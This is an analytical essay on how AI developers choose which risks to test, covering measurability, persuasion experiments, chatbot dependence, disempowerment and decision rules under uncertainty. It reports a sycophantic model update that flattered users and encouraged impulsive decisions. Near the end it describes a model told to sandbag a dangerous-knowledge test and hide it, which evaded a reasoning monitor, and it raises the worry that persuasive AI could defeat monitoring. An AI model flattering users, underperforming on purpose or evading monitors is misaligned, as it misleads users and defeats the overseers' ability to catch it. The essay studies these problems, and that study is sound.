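Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Loss of control and scheming are both hard to test for because a capable model could hide them. Yet OpenAI has published capability tiers for loss of control, and Anthropic gave scheming more pages than biology, hacking and AI research combined. The obvious explanation is that these risks are severe, since a developer that lost control of a model might never regain control.

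The founders' interests may also have influenced which domains are tested, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's approach draws on the original proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, which OpenAI credits to METR. This shows that METR's template spread, but not that METR's worries decided which domains went into it. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion as well as autonomy.

AI self-improvement is a mixed case, because software can score some AI research tasks but can't tell whether a model has reached OpenAI's threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examines the part that is hard to score. Based on two case studies, it reports preliminary evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research by themselves. It also notes that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, graded by a language model, as evidence of self-improvement.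 Anthropic had no program to mark the answers, so it used a less reliable judge instead of ignoring the question.

Government demand best explains the nuclear tests, which a US agency ran on Anthropic's model despite the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Governments also want hacking tests, partly to learn how far ahead their own countries' models are. On 23 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Officials can compare models this way only if every model takes the same test and gets a score, so government demand may itself favour domains that are easy to measure.

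Difficulty of measurement did not keep assessors from testing for loss of control and self-improvement. A proponent of the streetlight argument could reply that assessors choose the parts of these domains they can score. That may well be true, but it concerns how they test within a domain rather than which domains they test.

### Why environmental reporting fell

Developers can meter their electricity use, and they know which chips they used and for how long. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) covers 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Before 2019, no developer had directly reported a model's energy use or emissions. The share of models with such reports reached 10% in 2022 and then dropped sharply. By early 2025, developers were releasing most new notable models without even the information outsiders would need to estimate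 these figures. Reporting fell while researchers were developing better and easier ways to measure these impacts.

Reuel and colleagues' scores for developers' release reports show a similar decline. On their scale of 0 to 3, environmental reporting averaged 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, had already fallen to 0.50 a year later, and was 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first average covers only four models, and some of the drop may have come from a change in which developers were releasing models. But the differences between developers also count against a measurement explanation. Meta averaged 2.75 for environmental reporting, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic 0.

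Measurement difficulties may explain a little of that gap. Companies that rent computing power depend on their suppliers for information, and one interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some suppliers won't reveal the postcode of their data centre. Location matters because some regions have much cleaner electricity than others. Accounting methods can also give different results. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of emissions for Llama 3.3 based on the local electricity supply, but effectively zero after counting its purchases of renewable power.

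Still, even outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested an estimation method on 292 models whose developers had published the true total, and about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably do better for their own models. Yet Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) reported in August that neither had disclosed its emissions.

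This is strong evidence that being easy to measure is not enough to get something reported. It is weaker evidence about testing, because the companies may measure their emissions without publishing the results. Environmental impact is also not a dangerous capability, so its neglect can't explain why developers chose to test for hacking.

### Persuasion and power

OpenAI dropped persuasion even though researchers can measure it by experiment. Its stated reasons match two of the rival explanations, severity and what a developer can fix. Legal exposure explains why manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in 2026.

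But persuasion's place in the table is open to dispute, because it is easier to measure than loss of control but much harder to measure than hacking. Someone who counts it as hard to measure can treat its removal as evidence for the streetlight argument, but would then have to explain why OpenAI kept self-improvement, which has no better test.

Concentration of power is hard to measure, and hardly anyone tests for it. The streetlight argument predicts this, but so do most of the rival explanations. Developers can do little about how institutions respond to a power grab, and they may be reluctant to study a danger they could benefit from. The agencies that ask for national-security tests belong to governments, which might themselves be the ones grabbing power. Severity is the only explanation that predicts more testing than there is, at least if the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues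 are right to rank this risk so high.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When a danger is hard to score, assessors usually settle for a poor proxy, as they did with virology quizzes. Refusal rates are a poor proxy for this danger, but they are easy to measure. If scoring were the main obstacle, tests that use them ought to be common by now.

### What ten interviewees said

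In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in the field about why developers report so little about social impacts. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

One person who evaluates models at a startup gave the streetlight explanation, saying that sensitive content gets more attention because people know more about how to measure it, whereas the other social impacts are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". A university researcher attributed the attention to concern for reputation, saying that companies already count toxic output among their corporate risks and worry less that bias will embarrass them. Both may be right. Sensitive content is both easy to flag and embarrassing, so we can't tell from this case which reason matters more.

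Bias is a better test of whether something besides measurability explains which domains are tested. The university researcher overstated the case in saying that there were no evaluations for it, since benchmarks such as BBQ exist. An employee of a for-profit company said that bias got reasonable consideration but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Meta's record fits the employee's account better. The company reported its bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one, although it clearly knew how to run them.

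Another company employee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. The employee who spoke about bias added that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

These interviews show that people in the industry give all of these reasons, but ten conversations can't show how often each one is decisive. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals. Their questions may also have encouraged some answers, because the interview guide listed time, legal risk, reputational harm and lack of resources as possible barriers to reporting. It didn't list difficulty of measurement, though interviewees also rated how feasible it was to evaluate each subject. The interviews were about social impacts, so the reasons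 may differ for weapons and hacking, where a mistake could kill people.

### Do scorable dangers arrive first?

The best defence of the present pattern is that whatever makes a danger easy to score also makes it arrive sooner. Developers now train models partly with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this works only where someone can verify the output objectively, as in much of mathematics and coding.

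Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes only seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. If Wei is right, models will tend to become dangerous first in domains where assessors already have good tests. The streetlight argument's third premise, that ease of scoring is not closely tied to risk, will then be false for the near future.

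Hacking has followed this course. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicted in February 2026 that hacking agents would develop the way software agents had, partly because developers could train them in environments with verifiable results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would take to do them. That same February, the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the hacking trend.

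Broader measures also fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Ease of checking may also help a model while it works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that a model can write its own tests for software and keep revising until it passes. It estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy to verify than on METR's more varied set, and that their judgement is improving substantially more slowly. This is one researcher's estimate, based partly on his own experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the largest of these tasks are also easy to split into parts, and that this explains most of the success on them.

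Testing Wei's proposal properly requires comparing progress on tasks that are easy and hard to check, but the available data come almost entirely from tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, consists of machine-learning problems that a program also scores. Epoch AI suggests that progress on it did not accelerate because developers had not trained models for its unusual restrictions, such as a limit of five attempts, but there was also little early data for this measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks and found that models could handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software and reasoning than in operating a computer by sight, though both were improving at similar rates. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, and that people may choose benchmarks in domains where they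 expect quick progress.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) avoids this problem by having workers judge how well models did tasks from the labour market. Success rates rose quickly, and at a similar pace for short and long tasks. This suggests that progress reaches well beyond coding and mathematics, but the study compared tasks by length, not by how easy they were to check.

### Where the link breaks

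A reliable checker does not guarantee progress, because the model has to succeed sometimes before training has a success to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 47% chance of getting at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts, but the chance falls to 0.6% if it succeeds only once in ten thousand. Even hacking skills have developed unevenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that models did much worse in phases of a simulated attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering.

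Models can also improve at a dangerous skill that no program can check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a reward model that predicted how far each turn of a conversation would change a person's belief. It found that training for persuasion could make chatbots substantially more persuasive. Collecting that many conversations is slower and more expensive than running a program, but a well-funded campaign or company could do it. Models might therefore become more persuasive without the kind of automatic tests that accompanied their progress in hacking.

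The defence is also weaker for biology. A program can mark a virology question instantly, but growing a virus takes weeks, and nobody can repeat the process thousands of times to train a model. Developers probably test biology so heavily because an engineered pathogen could kill so many people, not because laboratory skill was likely to improve first. For concentration of power, the relevant skill may be ordinary competence at office work. AI agents that could replace officials would be dangerous if the wrong person controlled them, even if nobody had trained them to seize power.

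Where Wei's proposal holds, it justifies testing hacking early, but not neglecting other dangers. METR put computer use about two years behind software and reasoning. If harder-to-check dangers lagged by a similar amount, assessors would have about two years to develop tests for them, which is not long given that researchers have yet to agree on what manipulation is.

### How much measurability still explains

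Severity, as OpenAI defines it, fits the whole table reasonably well. Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control could each cause the mass casualties or enormous losses that its definition requires, while persuasion, environmental damage and concentration of power are harder to connect to harm on that scale. But the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harm, and they gave environmental harm and power centralisation about the same chance of catastrophe as misalignment. By their estimates, severity can't explain why developers give either so little attention. Difficulty of measurement may partly explain the lack of attention to power centralisation, but it can't explain the lack of attention to environmental harm. Severity also isn't fully independent of measurement, since OpenAI's definition favours harms that are easy to count.

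Ease of measurement is therefore probably a secondary influence on which domains developers test. They had good reasons to choose hacking and biology anyway, and they took up loss of control even though it is hard to measure. Ease of measurement seems to affect how they test within a domain much more, since assessors repeat question sets for every release but rarely run laboratory trials. Its influence on the choice of domains would look stronger if developers began testing for manipulation soon after someone published an inexpensive automatic test for it, without a new law or incident prompting them.

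## Can diffuse harms be measured?

Researchers have already measured parts of several diffuse harms, including political persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots and the delegation of personal decisions to AI. Experiments on volunteers can show what a model causes, but only over short periods. Records of ordinary use cover millions of conversations but rarely show what happened to anyone afterwards.

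### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. They used the before-and-after design described earlier, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. In conversations of up to ten turns, 19 language models argued for political positions that the researchers had chosen. On average, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

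The large sample let the researchers detect effects that a small experiment would miss. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Tailoring the arguments to each person, a widely feared form of manipulation, added less than half a point. The researchers also compared two versions of GPT-4o of similar size. The March 2025 version moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but the share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Developers can therefore use an experiment like this to find out whether an update has made a model more persuasive and less accurate.

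Checking the claims also helps distinguish honest arguments from misleading ones, which can get the same score in a persuasion test. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. In the conditions that persuaded people most, about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

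Newer models have since out-persuaded skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points in a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation, moved it by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of the AI's persuasive power evidently came from how much it could write, which a test in which raters judge one short message would miss.

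The methods that change people's opinions most may not be the ones that change their actions most. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to the AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes most, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques). A company that used attitude change to choose the least dangerous version of a model could therefore choose the wrong one.

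Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing across the 15 conditions of the first experiment or the eight strategies of the second. But with so few conditions, a correlation had to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

All these experiments used paid participants, and the conversations typically lasted 7 to 14 minutes. The results don't show how many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long, or what happens when rival campaigns use equally persuasive models on the same voters. They also don't cover unintended influence, such as the effect of talking daily for a year to a chatbot with a slight political slant.

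### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied slower effects. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

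By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have had another cause, such as the time of year. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used the chatbot more because they were having a bad month.

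In their randomised comparison of voice and text chatbots, Fang and colleagues found that people given a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people given text, after adjusting for time spent. But people also used voice more, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. The adjustment excludes any harm that voice might do by keeping people talking, so the adjusted figures don't show whether moving a company's users from text to voice would make them better or worse off overall.

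Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot raises emotional dependence by two points, on the trial's five-point scale, in one person out of a hundred and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average rises by only 0.02 points. Scores in the trial had a standard deviation of 0.73. Detecting that rise would therefore take about 21,000 people per group, by the formula used earlier for persuasion experiments (n ≈ 16 / d²). Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce that number, but the trial had only about 330 people for each type of chatbot.

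In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs such as loneliness, requests for emotional support, and the model calling the user by a pet name. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. They compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with its heaviest users, and found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

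Usage records can include people whom a trial of ordinary volunteers mostly misses, but they can't show how those people would have fared without the chatbot. A trial that recruited heavy users and asked a random half of them to cut back would come closer to showing this.

### Counting disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that is much harder to test for. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. For instance, a government that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and to listen to them. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits, that reason would be weaker. People could lose their influence over society, perhaps permanently, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning a coup. Each step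 might look sensible, as when a company replaces staff with AI to keep up with a competitor.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, turned a related problem into categories that they could count. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for each kind of distortion:

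- Reality distortion: in a severe case, the model confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion: in a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the model.
- Action distortion: in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

They applied these categories to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and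 lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Others had sent a message the model wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

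The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader who rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. Small errors also matter more when the harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

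Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person over time. Someone who asked a chatbot about every small decision for a year might appear in the data as hundreds of unrelated and mostly harmless conversations.

The method also misses most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. Yet a programmer might use Claude to write a system that replaces a department of clerks. The programmer could understand the facts, approve of the project and get the intended result, so the conversation would count as harmless. The clerks would lose income and bargaining power, but they don't appear in the conversation.

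Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking this wider process with measures for whole societies, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Statisticians already publish the workers' share, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. But there are few benchmarks for interpreting these measures. Nobody knows how far the workers' share could fall before people lost real influence, or whether government payments to citizens would make up for the loss.

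### The sycophantic update

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. A developer that trains a model to earn good ratings may therefore make this kind of harm more common.

OpenAI had already had a problem of this sort on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, the company said that its pre-release tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but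 none of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also said that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release if proxy measurements or testers' impressions pointed to problems with the model's behaviour, even when other results looked good. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it announced that the tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies.

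A developer can give a model a bad business plan and see whether it praises the plan. This test is about as easy to run as a virology quiz, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why it was missing. OpenAI added it after an embarrassing failure made the need obvious.

The failure was also unusually easy to notice for a diffuse harm, because the model changed overnight and users could compare it with the previous day's version. If it had become slightly more flattering each month for two years, users might not have complained and the model might not have been withdrawn. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose over a year in the ratings data they studied, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people had begun leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

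### Weighting by exposure

A model's failure rate on a test says little about total harm unless we also know how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 safety benchmarks, propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests in a category that the model declines, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into that category. One illustration combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

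| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Printed exposures per million | Recalculated exposures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,014 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula. Violence should be about 0.0015 of all requests instead of 0.0115, and sexual content about 0.0090 instead of 0.0012. The correction reverses their order and agrees with the paper's appendix, which describes exposure to sexual content as much more frequent than exposure to violence.

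The corrected figures still support the paper's main point. Refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but exposure to sexual content is about 800 times as common as exposure to self-harm content. The formula ignores severity, so sexual content isn't necessarily the greater danger. Self-harm content would still be the larger problem if one exposure to it did, on average, more than 800 times as much damage. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test questions, which may be worded quite differently.

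Assessors can estimate a diffuse harm from how often a situation arises, how often the model handles it badly, and how much damage that does. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests doesn't work for most of these harms, because users don't request them. Nobody asks a chatbot to make them dependent on it, for example. Yu and colleagues tried the estimation approach for American teenagers who discuss mental health with chatbots. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%.

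The absolute numbers are weak because the researchers had to assume how often teenagers have such conversations and used a language model to grade the replies. The comparison between companies is more reliable, since the assumed frequency is the same for both and cancels out, though it still depends on estimates of market share. It shows why reach matters for diffuse harm, since two models can get the same test score while the one with more users does far more damage.

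### Is a poor number worse than none?

Some people object that measuring a vague harm badly is worse than not measuring it. Yu and colleagues warn that good benchmark results can create a false sense of security. Schwartz and colleagues warn that expressing complex social phenomena mathematically can contribute to a "fallacy of objectivity". A number can narrow a concept to whatever someone managed to count, and Goodhart's law applies once the number becomes a target.

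Both problems could easily affect the study of disempowerment. A company might announce that fewer than one in a thousand of its conversations show severe potential for distortion, and readers might conclude that gradual disempowerment isn't happening, though most of that process takes place outside conversations. Or a developer might train a model to lower that rate, and the model could learn to answer every request for advice by asking what the user values. The rate would fall, but a person asking whether to leave a violent partner would get worse help. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that for people in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

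The objection holds when people can improve a number without reducing the harm and have a reason to do so. Thumbs-up ratings were a poor measure of how well ChatGPT served its users, and OpenAI seems to have made the model worse by training on them. The objection also holds when people give a number more weight than better evidence. The favourable results from the small group of users helped outweigh the expert testers' unease, which turned out to be justified. Without those results, OpenAI might have investigated the testers' concerns further.

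The objection also fails in part in this same case, because even a crude test for sycophancy would have been much better than none, provided OpenAI used it to detect changes and didn't train the model to pass it. Suppose a test catches only half of all sycophantic replies. If an update raises the true rate from 5% to 20%, the measured rate rises from 2.5% to 10%. Both figures are far too low, but the developer would still see the increase. This works only if the test's errors stay roughly the same from one version to the next. Testing both versions on the same stored prompts helps, because it rules out the changes in users that made the year-long trend in Claude's ratings hard to interpret.

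The objection is strongest against a single index of gradual disempowerment. To build one, researchers would have to decide how heavily to weight a one-point fall in workers' share of income relative to, say, a rise in the number of corporate decisions made by AI. They have no past case of a society losing its influence in this way to guide them, and the same data could show the problem growing or shrinking depending on the weights they chose. Publishing each measure separately would be better, because people who disagree about the measures' importance could still use them.

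## How should decisions be made about harms that have no good test?

Better measures of diffuse harm will take years to develop, but companies release new models every few months, so developers have to make decisions about some harms without a good test. They shouldn't treat an untested harm as if a test had shown it to be small. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an assessor who saw a 20% chance that a model was dangerous could lower it to 1% after the model failed a well-run easy test. If nobody runs a test, the chance is still 20%, even though the release report mentions no danger in either case.

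### How an untested harm gets through

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update went through at the time. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and experts spent time talking to the model. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version.

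OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not part of the release process. No sycophancy score could have stopped the update, and nobody had to show that sycophancy was under control. OpenAI later called the launch decision "the wrong call". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

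More severe harms can get through in the same way. Because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, even an extremely persuasive model would cross no threshold and trigger no safeguards, and OpenAI would have no verdict to publish. The Preparedness section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives verdicts on three categories: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. A reader could easily mistake these for a verdict on the whole model. OpenAI warns against a similar mistake in the alignment section, explaining that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model will behave well in other settings.

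### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

A developer can guard against this mistake by reversing the burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it was still working out whether the model needed stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company added them anyway because it wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use. OpenAI followed a similar rule when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

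Assessors can build the same caution into their scoring. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra refused many questions and scored 63%. Because a model may know an answer it refuses to give, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct. This raised the score to 90%, above the company's warning level of 80%.

Precaution has costs. The protections for Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is. Let L be the expected loss from a dangerous model without the safeguard, r the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and C its cost. The safeguard is worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous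 is greater than

C / (r · L).

Suppose the expected loss is $10 billion if a model is dangerous, and that either a classifier or a long delay would prevent half of it. A classifier that costs $50 million is worth adding if the chance of danger is above 1%, but a delay that costs $2 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 40%. Being unable to rule out danger may therefore justify the classifier but not the delay.

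Anthropic has run into this limit. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, and laboratory trials are too slow to settle whether the risk is high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company could add its own safeguards despite the doubt, but the doubt weakened its case for asking the rest of the industry to act. Partly for this reason, in February 2026 it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for all developers.

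The rule is harder to apply to diffuse harm. Anthropic could apply it to Opus 4 and not to the smaller Sonnet 4 because Sonnet's test results were well below the threshold. Without a test, the rule would cover every model or none. Diffuse harm is also harder for a classifier to recognise and block. A classifier can learn to spot requests for help growing a pathogen, but a conversation that makes someone slightly more dependent on a chatbot looks much like any other.

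### When monitoring can replace testing

For harmful manipulation, OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Its monitoring combines classifiers and other automated detection with human review and investigations, according to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. How well this works depends on how fast the harm builds up, how long people take to notice and respond, and how much of it they can undo.

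Sycophancy was a fairly favourable case. The update reached all users on 25 April, and by 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users may already have acted on bad advice, but a habit of depending on a chatbot probably takes longer than four days to form.

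Monitoring can't prevent a sudden harm. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, investigators may find the conversation only after people fall ill. Monitoring is also of little use if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can't see how people use their copies or take those copies back.

A slow harm can also defeat monitoring if it weakens people's ability to notice or respond. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone discovers a problem in the first month. If the monthly chance stays the same, there is a 7% chance that the problem goes unnoticed for a year. But if the chance halves every month because the model wins over the people who would have complained, there is a 65% chance that nobody ever discovers it.

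When OpenAI dropped persuasion, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that it could become this kind of harm, because a very persuasive model could talk people out of repairing the damage. He thinks this could begin well below OpenAI's old Critical threshold for persuasion, and that the model might also convince other AI systems.

That last possibility matters because companies use AI models as monitors. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In another test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack on a planted target, but such an attack is more obvious than persuasion. Neither experiment involved persuading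 the monitor, but the first shows that a monitoring method that works on one model can fail on the next.

Mowshowitz's objection doesn't seem to apply to the levels of persuasion measured so far. In the experiments with debaters, the researchers easily detected the AI's effect on opinion, so monitoring is a reasonable way to deal with today's influence operations. But a company can't rely on monitoring to discover that a model has become persuasive enough to undermine monitoring. It needs that warning before release, and persuasion experiments could provide it. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to run them even if monitoring remained its main defence.

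### Publishing what nobody tested

Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks documented their blind spots. They recommend stating which risks a benchmark covers, which it leaves out and what it assumes about how people will use the model. For example, the makers of a jailbreak test could state that it doesn't cover manipulation over several messages. Model developers could do the same for whole domains in their release reports. They could also explain whether they left a domain out because of secrecy, cost, the lack of an accepted method or a judgement that the risk is small, so that readers can challenge the explanation.

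One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic states that for now it will evaluate only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. It adds that models are probably strongest at AI research, and that faster progress there could soon bring the other dangers. This disclosure gives outsiders direct evidence, which they would otherwise lack, that ease of assessment influences what a developer tests.

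A list of untested domains takes little effort to write, but a company could copy it unchanged from one report to the next, or use it as an excuse for never doing the work. Attackers could also use it to learn which dangers nobody is checking for, though this matters less for harms that don't involve an attacker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's published plans and risk reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Outsiders can check a list of untested domains more easily than most such reports, because they can compare it with an independent list, such as the four risks in the EU's code.

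### Research money and expert judgement

A developer could also reserve part of its testing budget, perhaps a tenth, for domains that have no accepted test. This would protect research into better methods, which an assessor planning one year at a time would not fund.

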